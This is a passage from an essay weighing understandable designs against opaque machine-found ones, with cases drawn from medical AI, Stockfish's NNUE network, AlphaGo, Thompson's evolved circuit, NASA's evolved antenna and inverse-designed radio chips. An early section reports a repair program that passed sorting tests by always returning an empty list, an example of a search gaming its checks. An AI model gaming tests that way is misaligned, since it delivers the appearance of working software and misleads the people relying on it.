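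London also argues that explanations can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning. The theory was plausible and easy to explain, but clinical trials eventually showed that it was wrong. He concludes that when causal knowledge is incomplete, careful testing deserves more trust than a good explanation, and that choosing a less accurate model because it is simpler puts patients at risk. He would use each opaque system only for tasks on which trials had shown it to be accurate, compare it with standard care and keep auditing it.

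Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, replies that doctors owe patients an explanation even when the system is reliable. He would allow opaque systems only for patients in dire straits, or where the doctor can confirm the answer independently. *“Just” accuracy?* accepts London's point about the uncertainty of medical knowledge but argues that fairness requires explanations when hospitals allocate scarce resources. Both replies add to what a medical decision has to achieve, without disputing London's account of aspirin or lithium.

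### What specifications leave out

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, agree that many systems need no explanation. Some have no serious consequences when they fail. Others, such as aircraft collision avoidance, address problems that have been studied and tested well enough for people to trust the result. They argue that explanation becomes necessary when the problem statement is incomplete, and they distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty. An engineer can include a possible ten-metre position error in a calculation, but not a requirement that nobody wrote down. For example, a medical system might choose the treatments that lower cholesterol most without considering whether patients will keep taking them.

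Searches are good at finding such omissions. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolved lens system that scored twice as well as designs earlier researchers had thought were probably optimal. It met the formal specification, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. In another case, a program called GenProg had to repair faulty sorting software. The tests checked whether the output was in order, and GenProg made the software always return an empty list.

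A proof that the output is in order would not have caught this, because an empty list is in order. The specification also has to require that the output contain exactly the items in the input. Those two requirements fully define a correct result for sorting, though not its speed or memory use, but nobody has a comparable list for safe driving.

Checked programs can also fail because of the software and assumptions around them. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) found 16 bugs in three verified systems that run across several computers. The verified parts relied on false assumptions. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports a similar problem in a verified version of the compression library zlib. One bug was in a part without a specification, and another was in the runtime, the software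 that programs written in the language Lean depend on.

Kleppmann concedes that the hard part will become choosing what to prove, though he thinks this is much easier than writing proofs by hand. *Intent Formalization* (2026) treats that choice as a major unsolved problem, made more urgent because many people now accept AI-written code with little or no review. *SWE-Proof* (2026), which provides specifications and verified solutions for 500 real programming tasks, has evidence for both sides. Verification caught many defects that ordinary tests missed, and AI agents solved many more tasks when they had a correct specification. But they gained nothing when they had to write their own, because their specifications left out part of the required behaviour.

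London could answer that people should write better specifications. He discusses a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower-risk than others. They were less likely to die because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. The rating accurately forecast deaths under normal care, but it would have been dangerous to use it to decide who could do without intensive care. London recommends stating exactly which decision a system is for and testing it on that decision. That is good advice, but somebody first has to notice that these two uses differ, and seeing how a model treats asthma is one way to notice.

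People who would replace understanding with checks can accept any estimate of how much performance is lost by requiring designs to be understandable. They disagree with those who think the loss is large only about whether anyone has to accept it. They must also deny that a later explanation adds much protection to a sound check, although that protection is a large part of the reason to repay an intellectual debt. If the performance gap between machine-found and understandable designs is mostly illusory, they may still be right, but dropping the demand for understanding would then improve performance very little.

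### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down to five questions that evidence can help answer:

1. How big is the gap when only the understood part changes? Replacing one human-designed part of a system and leaving the rest alone would separate the effect of opacity from that of extra computation. A small gap would favour the view that the price is mostly apparent.
2. Does the gain depend on breaking design rules, such as keeping parts separate? If a search does just as well within those rules, requiring legibility costs little. If it has to break them, explaining the result may take much longer.
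3. Does checking suffice? This depends on how completely people can specify a task, and the answer may differ between compiled code and medical care.
4. Does the gain survive new conditions? If it doesn't, the measured price is too high, and a check made under the discovery conditions gives false comfort.
5. Did the human rival have equal effort? If more tuning of the legible design closes the gap, the price was only apparent.

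## Chess and Go: replacing human concepts inside a working engine

Chess comes closest to showing what happens when engineers replace only the part of a system that they understand. In August 2020 the developers of Stockfish, a free chess engine that volunteers maintain, added a neural network to do a job that expert-written rules had done, and left the rest of the program unchanged. For nearly three years anyone could switch between the rules and the network, play thousands of games on the same computer and compare the results.

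### How an engine chooses a move

A chess engine has two main parts. The search tries out sequences of moves and replies. The evaluation function scores the position at the end of each sequence, with a positive number if White stands better and a negative one if Black does. The engine then works backwards from these scores, assuming that each side picks its best option.

Suppose White has two possible moves. After the first, Black can reach a position worth +0.5 or one worth −1.0. After the second, Black can reach +0.2 or +0.3. Black would choose −1.0 in the first case and +0.2 in the second, so White should play the second move.

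The Stockfish team estimates that even at millions of positions a second, a complete search could look only about eight to ten half-moves ahead, because the number of possible lines grows so fast. Stockfish therefore skips moves that look poor and searches further along important lines, such as those with checks. In deep searches, version 15.1 considered only about 1.5 moves per turn on average. The search relies partly on the evaluation function to decide what to skip, so changing either one affects how well the other works.

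### The expert rules and the network

Stockfish's handcrafted, or classical, evaluation started with the value of the pieces on the board, then added or subtracted points for concepts that chess players talk about. King safety depended on the pawns sheltering the king and the enemy pieces attacking nearby squares. Pawn structure covered weaknesses, such as doubled and isolated pawns, and strengths, such as passed pawns, which no enemy pawn can stop. Other terms covered how freely the pieces could move, which pieces were under threat and how much space each side controlled. Experts chose the concepts, and the developers tuned the numbers by running huge numbers of games on Fishtest, a network of volunteers' computers.

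Engineers could understand this evaluation. They could predict which terms would fall if White's king lost its pawn shelter, and could delete a term to see how much weaker the engine became. Lichess' *SF wiki exploration* links to a spreadsheet in which the project estimated what each term was worth. With either this evaluation or the network, nobody could work out Stockfish's final choice of move by hand, because it depended on millions of positions.

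The replacement is called NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network", and programmers first used it in shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Its basic inputs are facts such as "there is a white knight on f3". Each fact has its own list of weights, and the network's first layer adds up the lists for all the facts that are true. When a knight moves, most of the facts stay the same, so the engine only has to correct the total:

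new total = old total − weights for the knight's old square + weights for its new square

A few small layers then turn the totals into a single evaluation. The shortcut makes the network fast enough to run on an ordinary processor, although Stockfish searches only about half as many positions per second with the network as without it.

The developers trained the network on millions of positions, each labeled with the score from a search of moderate depth. The network learned to estimate that score without looking ahead. Early training data came largely from searches that used the handcrafted evaluation, so human chess knowledge helped train the network that replaced it. Learned weather forecasts similarly rely on physics-based models for their training data. But the trained network has no separate term for king safety that a developer could inspect or delete.

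### Turning rating points into results

Chess players measure strength in Elo points, on a scale devised by the physicist Arpad Elo. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, that player can expect to score:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. With a 100-point advantage, the expected score is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.562), or 64 per cent. With a 250-point advantage, it is 81 per cent.

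Testers use the formula in reverse. In a test that Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports, the version with the network won 24,193 games, lost 8,543 and drew 27,264 against the version with the handcrafted evaluation. That is 37,825 points from 60,000 games, or 63 per cent:

D = 400 × log₁₀(0.630 ÷ 0.370) ≈ 93 points

A rating gap of 250 points in one test could be noticeably smaller in another, because the gap depends on the test conditions. Top engines draw most of their games from balanced openings, and draws pull the score towards 50 per cent. The Stockfish team gives the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws, a convincing victory that works out at a rating gap of only about 60 points. Testers therefore often start games from positions that clearly favour one side, which produces fewer draws and larger gaps. Pohl (2026), in *VLTC Stockfish testing*, used such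 openings for 27,000 games between Stockfish 19 and other top engines, mostly versions of Stockfish. White won 36.5 per cent of them and Black 0.1 per cent.

### How the gap grew

The 93-point result came from very fast games, with ten seconds a side plus a tenth of a second per move. A second test, with twice the time and eight processor threads, showed a gain of 89 points. Copeland, in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*, rounded the gain up to 100. Both versions had the same thinking time, so these figures already account for the network's slower speed.

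The project's later estimate is much higher. Stockfish's *Syzygy tablebases*, a copy of part of its wiki, says the handcrafted evaluation was about 250 points weaker, though it does not describe a test. Pohl (2025), who runs a well-known rating list, found a gap of 295 points in *Comparison between SF 16 NNUE and SF 16 HCE*. Pohl tested Stockfish 16 with each evaluation against other engines, using openings that favour one side. It scored 3,779 with the network, which placed it sixth on the list, and 3,484 with the handcrafted evaluation, which placed it 103rd.

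| Comparison | Gap in Elo points | Expected score of the stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| Network against handcrafted evaluation, August 2020, one thread | 93 | 63% |
| The same, with eight threads and twice the time | 89 | 63% |
| Project's later estimate | about 250 | 81% |
| Stockfish 16 with each evaluation, March 2025 | 295 | 85% |
| Network plus a little handcrafted evaluation against network alone, 2023 | 1.7 to 2.4 | just over 50% |

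### What the removal test measured

The last row of the table dates from July 2023, when the developers decided to delete the handcrafted evaluation, about a quarter of Stockfish's code. Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation* reports three tests of 100,000 games each. In the first, the engine without the old code won 24,916 games, lost 25,592 and drew the rest, a loss of 2.35 Elo. The other two tests showed losses of 1.74 and 1.70 Elo.

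These figures are consistent with a gap of 250 points because they come from a different comparison. By 2023 Stockfish used the network almost everywhere, and used the handcrafted evaluation only when one side was so far ahead in material that the game was nearly decided and speed mattered more than accuracy. The removal test therefore compared the network alone with the network plus a little help from the handcrafted evaluation. The 250-point figure compares the network with an engine that uses only the handcrafted evaluation.

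The handcrafted evaluation had been contributing less and less to this mixed engine. In August 2020, according to the Chessprogramming wiki, using it in unbalanced positions and the network elsewhere gained about 20 points over using the network everywhere. By 2023 the gain was about two, and the developers removed the handcrafted evaluation, accepting a slightly weaker engine because they no longer thought the code was worth maintaining. So the strongest version of Stockfish in 2023 still contained some chess knowledge that people could understand.

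In version 16.1, the Stockfish team filled the gap with a small, fast network that evaluated positions that were easy to judge. They removed it in version 19 because the engine played better when the main network handled some of those positions.

### Whether the old evaluation had a fair chance

After Pohl published his 295-point result, the engine programmer Jörg Oster objected that Stockfish's developers had spent years improving the search around the network. Some of those improvements might not help the handcrafted evaluation, or might even hurt it. Suppose the search skips a move whenever the evaluation falls short of what is needed by more than a set margin. The best margin depends on how large the evaluation's errors usually are, so one that suits the network could make the engine miss good moves when it uses the handcrafted evaluation.

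The same problem comes up when developers compare networks. In the GitHub thread *Separate NNUE nets progress tests*, one contributor warns that putting a very old network into the current engine would make it look worse than it is. Another suggests testing both networks in both the old engine and the new one.

Pohl's list allows a rough version of that test for the handcrafted evaluation (HCE). It includes an engine called "Stockfish final HCE", rated 3,470. The name suggests that this was the last version before Stockfish added the network, with a search that suited the old rules. If so, the handcrafted evaluation gained only 14 points from three years of changes to the search. This suggests that the newer search did not weaken the old evaluation overall. But three years of work on a search designed for the old rules would probably have gained more than 14 points, so Oster's objection is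 still partly valid.

In August 2020 the mismatch favoured the handcrafted evaluation, because the search had been developed around it and the network was new. Two days after adding the network, a developer wrote that the search now seemed "really far from optimal state" and began adjusting it (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20200808-0635*, 2020). The early gap of about 90 points is therefore a cautious estimate of how much strength Stockfish would have lost by keeping an evaluation that people could understand.

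The later figures have a bigger weakness than the one Oster raised. After 2020 the developers stopped changing the handcrafted evaluation but kept improving the network, so the gap of 250 or 295 points comes partly from comparing a maintained design with an abandoned one. The network also learned from better data, which by version 19 included hundreds of billions of positions scored by a network from the rival engine Leela Chess Zero. Nobody gave the handcrafted evaluation comparable help, although an automatic procedure could have adjusted its numbers to fit the same scores. The gap probably did grow after 2020, but these comparisons can't show how much of the growth came from neglect of the handcrafted evaluation.

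### What some players lost

The developer of ShashChess, a modified version of Stockfish, complained in 2023 that the Stockfish project had thrown away a useful tool for people trying to improve at chess, its handcrafted evaluation. He argued that even Magnus Carlsen could learn little from losing to an engine rated hundreds of points higher. He wanted a weaker opponent that played like a person, not one that made random mistakes, as weakened engines often do. With the handcrafted evaluation, he could switch off individual terms, such as one for a particular pawn weakness, to imitate a player who didn't yet understand them.

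syzygy (2023), in *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, the forum thread where the argument took place, replied that Stockfish's purpose is to be strong, that the old code was a burden to maintain and that older versions remain available. Althoff asked whether a network trained on games by players of the right strength would do the job. The ShashChess developer mentioned an existing project of that kind, Maia, but still preferred terms that he could turn on and off.

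Such a network could imitate a club player's mistakes without showing which idea the player was missing. A difference of 250 Elo points matters a great deal to an engine programmer trying to win a tournament, but hardly at all to a coach, because Stockfish with its handcrafted evaluation was already stronger than any human. The coach could therefore insist on an evaluation that people can understand without losing anything useful.

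### The strongest engines in 2026

Stockfish is still the strongest engine overall, and all its main rivals use neural networks to evaluate positions. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports that Stockfish beat a newcomer, Reckless, by 59 to 41 in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) in April 2026. Leela Chess Zero, the runner-up in each of the previous six seasons, uses a much larger network that runs on graphics processors. Blass (2026), in *TCEC S29 Superfinal*, lists scores for Leela of between 41.5 and 48 out of 100 in finals it lost to Stockfish.

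The lead is smaller in some variants. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) lists Reckless eight points ahead of Stockfish 18 at Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions, and seven points behind it at Chess324, a related variant. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

Stockfish 19 followed in September 2026. On Pohl's list for very long games, it is 94 points above Stockfish 16, the last release to include the handcrafted evaluation. Adding this to the earlier 295 points would put the best engine almost 400 points above the handcrafted evaluation, but the sum is only a rough guide because the two tests used different time limits.

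Some familiar chess ideas have also returned. When the developers deleted the handcrafted evaluation, they wrote that they had hoped to use it for extra network inputs, but that this had not worked out. In 2026 they added related inputs. Stockfish 18 gave the network information about which pieces threaten which, and version 19 added information about pairs of pawns. People can explain why these inputs might help, but training still determines how the network uses them.

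### AlphaZero against Stockfish

Before 2020, anyone comparing human chess knowledge with machine learning had to compare whole programs. The most famous comparison was between Stockfish 8 and AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that started with only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. In December 2017 DeepMind reported that AlphaZero had won 28 of 100 games, drawn 72 and lost none, a score of 64 per cent, equivalent to a gap of 100 Elo points.

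Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, objected to the conditions. Each side had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish couldn't save time on easy moves and spend it on hard ones. It had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already searched, very little for 64 processor threads. The version was also about a year old. AlphaZero ran on four of Google's specialised chips, and it isn't obvious how many ordinary processors would have been a fair match.

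Google DeepMind's full paper, published in *Science* a year later, addressed several of these objections. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds a move, and Stockfish 8 ran on 44 processor cores with 32 gigabytes of memory for stored positions. Over 1,000 games AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew 839, a score of 57.5 per cent. That is a gap of about 52 Elo points, half the original figure, although longer thinking time also tends to produce more draws. AlphaZero also beat a newer version of Stockfish and one with a book of prepared openings.

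AlphaZero was clearly stronger than Stockfish 8 in these matches, but the cause is hard to isolate because the two differed in evaluation, kind of search and hardware. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million.

The lead also didn't last. Leela Chess Zero, which began as an open-source version of AlphaZero, won two TCEC finals in 2019 and 2020. But in the final that ended in July 2020, a June version of Stockfish, still with its handcrafted evaluation, beat Leela by 53.5 to 46.5. At that point, an engine with an understandable evaluation was at least a match for the best opaque one on the tournament's hardware. Within weeks, Stockfish's own neural network had opened a gap of about 90 rating points over the handcrafted evaluation. By these measures, requiring an understandable evaluation sacrificed about 50 points of strength in 2018, roughly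 none in June 2020 and at least 90 in August.

### Move 37

In Go, no understandable program was strong enough for a close comparison. Before AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's first Go program, the best programs judged a position mainly by playing out many partly random games from it, guided by simple patterns. AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against such programs, a gap of more than 1,000 Elo points. This estimate is uncertain because it depends on a single lost game. AlphaGo also used new networks both to choose moves and to evaluate positions, so the gap reflects both changes.

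AlphaGo then beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one in March 2016. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone diagonally above one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Players usually make this kind of move on a lower line, because on the fifth it seems to give the opponent too much territory along the side. Some commentators first took it for a mistake. AlphaGo's model of human play estimated a chance of about one in 10,000 that a person would choose the move, but its search selected it, and AlphaGo won the game.

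Professionals could soon explain how AlphaGo's move 37 built influence towards the centre and worked with stones elsewhere, so the common claim that it was beyond human understanding goes too far. Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which turned that game in his favour, was about as unlikely by AlphaGo's estimate. A surprising move also isn't necessarily much better than an ordinary one. To measure what a professional would have given up by playing a different move, someone would need to compare AlphaGo's chances of winning after that move with its chances after move 37. Amateurs have since beaten much stronger Go programs with unusual tactics, so even a program's own estimate of its chances can be badly wrong.

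### Perfect play without reasons

Endgame tablebases list the correct result for every chess position with only a few pieces left. A program builds one by starting from all possible checkmates and working backwards. If White can move to a position already marked as a win for White, the program marks the current position as a win for White. If every move by Black leads to a position that White wins, the program marks Black's position as lost. Any position still unmarked when the process finishes is a draw. A student can follow the procedure, and every entry is correct if the program has no errors.

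The procedure behind the table is transparent and its results are proven, but the table gives no reasons for them, and nobody can explain most of the play. The longest forced win with seven pieces takes 549 moves against the best defence, and for long stretches even grandmasters can't say what the winning side is trying to achieve.

Tablebases also differ in what they record. An older format, Nalimov, stores the number of moves to checkmate. The Syzygy format, which Stockfish uses, stores a distance to the next capture or pawn move. This takes less space and accounts for the rule that players can claim a draw after 50 moves without either. A program that chose moves only by these distances could needlessly give away its queen if the position was still won afterward. Stockfish avoids this by using the table to find all the moves that keep the win or draw, then searching among those.

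The complete seven-piece set of endgame tables takes up about 17 terabytes but adds little to Stockfish's strength. The Chessprogramming wiki puts the gain from six-piece tables at 2.7 Elo points for version 15. Most games are probably decided before so few pieces remain, and Stockfish already plays most simple endings well. A chess engine therefore loses very little without this perfect but unexplained play, although anyone who must know for certain whether a particular ending is a draw still needs the tables.

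### An experiment that would settle the size of the gap

A simple first step would be to have a program retune the search settings of Stockfish 16, which contains both evaluations, for the handcrafted one. If the 295-point gap fell to 200, about a third of it would have come from the mismatch that Oster described. Retuning wouldn't make up for the years in which nobody improved the handcrafted evaluation.

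A fuller test would start with two copies of Stockfish from July 2020, just before developers added the network. One team would improve the handcrafted evaluation while the other developed a network. The teams would get equal programming time, the same number of test games and the same training positions, including those scored by Leela's network. Each team could change its search to suit its evaluation. Testers would then try each evaluation with each search, at several time limits, from balanced and unbalanced openings and against other engines.

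The handcrafted evaluation would also have to stay understandable. With enough data, the first team might add thousands of tiny corrections that improved its results but nobody could explain. To check for this, testers could show the developers new positions, change one feature in each, such as the pawns in front of a king, and ask them to predict roughly how the evaluation would change. If the developers were often wrong, the team would have to simplify its rules before the final matches.

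If the two engines finished within 50 points of each other, most of the 250-point gap would have come from neglecting the handcrafted evaluation. If the network still led by 200 points or more, Stockfish would have gained almost as much strength from giving up human concepts as its developers estimate.

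## Circuits, antennas and radio chips: dropping the rules that keep designs understandable

Stockfish's developers changed how the engine evaluates positions but kept the evaluation separate from the search. Hardware designers can let a search ignore such divisions. Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex made the best-known case for doing so. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, argued that it is impractical to design a circuit directly from the physics of every piece of metal and silicon in it, so engineers follow rules that keep the problem manageable. They split the circuit into parts they can understand separately, limit how the parts affect one another, and then treat groups of parts the same way. Most digital circuits also have a clock, a regular pulse that tells every part when to act, which lets engineers ignore what the voltages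 do between pulses.

A search can ignore these rules, and Thompson expected that it would then get more out of the same silicon. If he was right, the rules that make circuits understandable also exclude useful behaviour.

### Telling two tones apart without a clock

Thompson used a 10-by-10-cell corner of a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that a computer can rewire by loading new settings. Each cell could compute a simple logic function of signals from its four neighbours, or pass those signals along. Eighteen bits configured each cell, so a string of 1,800 bits described a whole circuit.

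The circuit had to distinguish square-wave tones of 1 and 10 kilohertz by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock, or with a resistor and capacitor to time the input, but Thompson allowed neither. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, and the tones' periods are about 100,000 times longer than that. Many people thought the task was impossible.

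A genetic algorithm worked on a population of 50 circuits. In each round it kept the best circuit unchanged and bred 49 others, mostly from high-ranking parents, with an average of 2.7 random bit changes in each. It tested every circuit on the real chip, with five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and a separate device added up the output voltage during each burst:

score = 1/10 × |k₁ × (total for the 1 kHz bursts) − k₂ × (total for the 10 kHz bursts)|

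Thompson chose the constants k₁ and k₂, which are almost equal, so that a circuit that merely copied its input to its output would score zero. The formula gives partial credit to a circuit whose output is slightly higher for one tone than for the other. His earlier attempts, which checked only whether the output counted as a logical 0 or 1, failed.

The best circuit in the first population produced 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 rounds, the best one mostly copied the input. By round 650 it responded differently to the two tones, and at about round 2,550 it produced waveforms that Thompson said would look "utterly absurd" to a digital designer. The last stray spikes disappeared at about round 4,100. The full run of 5,000 rounds took two to three weeks, while Thompson worked on something else.

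To find out which cells mattered, Thompson had a program hold one cell after another at a constant 0 or 1, leaving each one fixed if performance didn't suffer. That left 32 working cells. A few of them had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit got worse when he fixed them. Fixing one of these made it much worse, even though no other cell used the result of that cell's logic. Thompson suspected that neighbouring cells were affecting each other through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling. Engineers normally design circuits so that such effects don't matter. An analysis published in 1999 explained more of the mechanism.

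### Heat, relocation and other chips

Thompson's circuit tolerated more change in its surroundings than people often suggest when they retell the story. During evolution the chip's temperature stayed within 5 degrees of about 31°C, and the finished circuit worked perfectly across that 10-degree range. When he heated the chip to 43°C with a 60-watt light bulb, the output for the 10 kHz tone dropped to 0 volts for a small fraction of the time. When he cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, the output for the 1 kHz tone briefly jumped to 5 volts. At its usual temperature, the circuit also handled tones that weren't used during its evolution, giving a steady 5 volts for anything above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts for anything below 1.6 kHz.

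Thompson then loaded the final population onto a different region of the same chip. The score of the previously best circuit fell by about 7 per cent, but another member of the population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score there. After 100 more rounds, the search recovered perfect performance. At five seconds per circuit, 100 rounds take about seven hours, which is a long time to spend on every manufactured chip. Thompson proposed scoring each candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures, so that the search would be exposed to more of the variation a product has to handle.

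The experiment became hard to repeat when the manufacturer, Xilinx, stopped making the chip. Its settings format had been public, but manufacturers kept the formats of later chips secret. Hobbyists and researchers eventually worked out the format of another company's chip, and Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter used that chip to evolve two circuits without a clock (*Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, 2021). One circuit had to make its output voltage swing as much as possible, and the other had to produce pulses at a set rate. The search made progress on both tasks within 100 rounds, although the pulse rate drifted by as much as 100 hertz. This is good evidence that Thompson's method works on modern chips, but the researchers did not repeat the tone task.

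They also loaded one hand-designed oscillator onto four chips of the same model. Its frequency ranged from 9.37 to 9.91 megahertz, a spread of about 6 per cent. A circuit that relies on the exact delays in one chip could easily malfunction on another.

### The missing human rival

Thompson did not build a conventional circuit for comparison. He thought it reasonable to claim that a human designer would have needed much more silicon, but admitted that "genius designers" could always prove him wrong. His experiment shows that a search can succeed without the usual rules, but not how much extra silicon a circuit that followed them would have needed.

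A rough calculation suggests that an engineer could build a rival by wiring some of the cells into a ring, so that a circulating signal serves as a clock. At about 10 million ticks a second, roughly the rate of Whitley and colleagues' oscillator, the input would stay high for 500 ticks with the faster tone and 5,000 with the slower one. A ten-stage counter could check whether the input had stayed high for more than about 1,000 ticks. A 6 per cent difference between chips would not matter, because the two tones are so far apart.

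That circuit might fit into 100 cells. Whether it would fit into 32 depends on details such as whether the engineer could use the storage element in each cell, which Thompson's search left unused. Anyone who already had a clock on the circuit board could solve the task easily and would lose nothing by rejecting the evolved circuit.

### An antenna for three small satellites

NASA's Space Technology 5 (ST5) antenna did have a human-designed rival. The mission launched three satellites, each about half a metre across, in March 2006. According to Linden, Hornby and colleagues, each antenna had to weigh less than 165 grams and fit inside a cylinder about 15 centimetres high and wide. Between 40 and 80 degrees from its axis, it needed at least the gain of an ideal antenna that radiates equally in all directions. The limits on reflected power work out at less than 1 per cent at the transmitting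 frequency, 8,470 megahertz, and less than 4 per cent at the receiving frequency, about 7,209 megahertz.

The team used two evolutionary methods. One was the loop that Lohn and colleagues ran on the positions of a wire's bends. The other evolved short sets of building instructions. One instruction added a piece of wire of a given length, and others changed the direction in which the next piece would point. The instructions formed a tree, which allowed the wire to branch. A program followed them to build one arm, made three copies at right angles to each other and to the original, and simulated the whole antenna. Lower scores were better:

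score = reflection penalty × error in signal strength × count of directions that were too weak

The reflection penalty stopped falling once an antenna was slightly better than required, so it did not push the search to reduce reflection further.

While the first evolved antenna was undergoing flight tests, NASA changed the orbit. The antenna now also had to work within 40 degrees of its axis, although it needed only about a third of the ideal antenna's strength there. A design with four identical arms couldn't do this, because its symmetry leaves a dead spot along the axis. The engineers switched to a single arm. They also ruled out branches, which had been hard to make precisely, and began penalising uneven coverage, because each satellite would spin about 40 times a minute. Within a month they had designed and built a prototype. Tests at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center confirmed that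 it met the new requirements, and the antenna became the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

The quick redesign required engineers who knew why the old shape would fail, as well as the algorithm that usually gets the credit. They would not have learned from the search that they should give up the four arms.

### The contractor's helix

Before the evolved antenna, the mission's managers had hired a contractor to design one by conventional methods. The contractor produced a quadrifilar helix, which has four wires wound in a spiral and a separate circuit that sets the timing of the signal in each wire. Engineers know what these parts do. Linden and colleagues compared pairs of antennas on a model of the satellite, since each satellite carries two:

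| Antennas on the satellite model | Efficiency |
|---|---|
| Two helices | 38% |
| One helix and one evolved antenna | 80% |
| Two evolved antennas | 93% |

At face value, the evolved pair was 145 per cent more efficient than the helices. Linden and colleagues attribute the evolved antenna's lower power needs to strong signals over a wider range of angles. It also had fewer parts because it didn't need the timing circuit. It took about three person-months to design and build, compared with about five for the helix.

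There are two reasons to be careful with the 145 per cent figure. The evolved antenna in the published satellite-model measurements has a different label from the one that flew, so the efficiency figures may belong to an earlier design. More importantly, one contractor's helix is a poor substitute for the best antenna that people can understand. Linden and colleagues mention that other researchers had already applied evolutionary algorithms to quadrifilar helices. A fairer comparison would have been with a helix tuned by the same kind of algorithm, for the same satellite and with as many simulations.

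The team's next antenna, for a NASA communications satellite, came close to showing what such tuning can do. The engineers decided in advance that it would be a crossed Yagi, a row of metal crosses along a central axis, related to the old rooftop television aerial. The algorithm chose only the height, the sizes of the crosses and the gaps between them. The specification called for two kinds of antenna element, one that only received and one that also transmitted. The algorithm found a single design that met both sets of requirements, which simplified the system while keeping a form that antenna engineers understand. Laboratory tests agreed well with the simulation.

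### Radio chips made of metal tiles

Radio-frequency chips send and receive the signals in phones, car radars and satellite links. Their transistors amplify the signal, and metal structures between the transistors pass it on with as little loss as possible. Engineers normally build these structures from components with known functions, such as spiral inductors, capacitors and straight lines.

Inverse design drops that requirement. The engineer specifies how the structure should behave and divides the available area into small tiles, and a search then fills each tile with metal or leaves it empty. The results look like QR codes. A grid of only 15 by 15 tiles has about 5 × 10⁶⁷ possible layouts, and testing each candidate requires a slow simulation of its electromagnetic fields.

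A neural network can do most of the simulator's work. For *Deep Learning-Driven Black-Box Doherty Power Amplifier with Pixelated Output Combiner* (2026), Zhou, Chang and Widén simulated 77,000 random layouts at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden to train such a network. Each simulation took about 24 seconds, and the full set took 129 hours with four running at a time. Rotating and mirroring the layouts gave eight training examples from each simulation. The network learned to predict from a pattern of tiles how signals would travel between the structure's connections. A genetic algorithm then used these predictions to score candidates. In each round it kept the ten best layouts, added some random ones and bred the rest, flipping between 1 and 10 per cent of the tiles.

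The time saved grows with the length of the search. Scoring a million candidates in the simulator would have taken about ten weeks. But the speed doesn't depend on the layouts being hard to understand. Someone could train a similar network on layouts made of spirals and straight lines, and use it to tune them just as quickly.

The Chalmers group used its method for a Doherty amplifier, in which a second transistor helps the main one when the signal is strong. A combiner joins the two outputs. The engineers used measurements of the transistors to calculate the electrical behaviour the combiner needed, so they knew what its pattern of tiles had to achieve but not how it would do it. They built two amplifiers on circuit boards. At 2.75 gigahertz, both delivered more than 25 watts, with a peak efficiency above 74 per cent. At about an eighth of full power, where a Doherty amplifier is meant to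 be efficient, both still exceeded 52 per cent.

Earlier amplifiers based on the same theory used combiners made from transmission lines, capacitors and inductors. A combiner of that kind, tuned for the same transistors with the same number of simulations, would be a good understandable design to compare with the machine-found one. The newer amplifiers' efficiency figures alone don't show how much worse it would have been.

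### The chips from Princeton and USC

A Princeton University group led by the electrical engineer Kaushik Sengupta has taken inverse design from single components towards whole chips. In *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers*, Karahan, Liu and Sengupta (2023) also replaced the simulator with a neural network, which they used to design the output structure of an amplifier. The amplifier worked from 30 to 94 gigahertz, an unusually wide range. It delivered between about 47 and 89 milliwatts and turned 16 to 24.7 per cent of the power it drew into added signal. *End-to-end RFIC Topology Synthesis and Design combining Reinforcement learning and Inverse Design* (2025) adds reinforcement learning to choose the circuit's arrangement and settings, while inverse design supplies the metal structures. The group fabricated and measured chips designed this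 way.

Reports differ on how these chips compare with human designs. Sengupta has written that the prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency, according to *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones* (Toohey, 2026). Electronics For You reports more cautiously that the generated layouts matched experienced engineers' designs and sometimes outperformed them. Beating the best published circuits is an achievement, but it is an imperfect measure of how much performance is lost by requiring designs to be understandable. A published circuit may use different transistors or a different manufacturing process, and its designers may have prioritized another property, such as size.

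Vinay Chenna and Hossein Hashemi at the University of Southern California (USC) don't use a neural network, because they estimate that generating enough training data would take several decades. *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (Gruet, 2026), an article published by the university, reports that their layouts use up to seven layers of metal and that a single component can have 10³²⁴ possible layouts. Their program starts with an ordinary structure, such as a spiral, and adds or removes metal at random. It runs a full simulation after each change and keeps the change only if performance improved.

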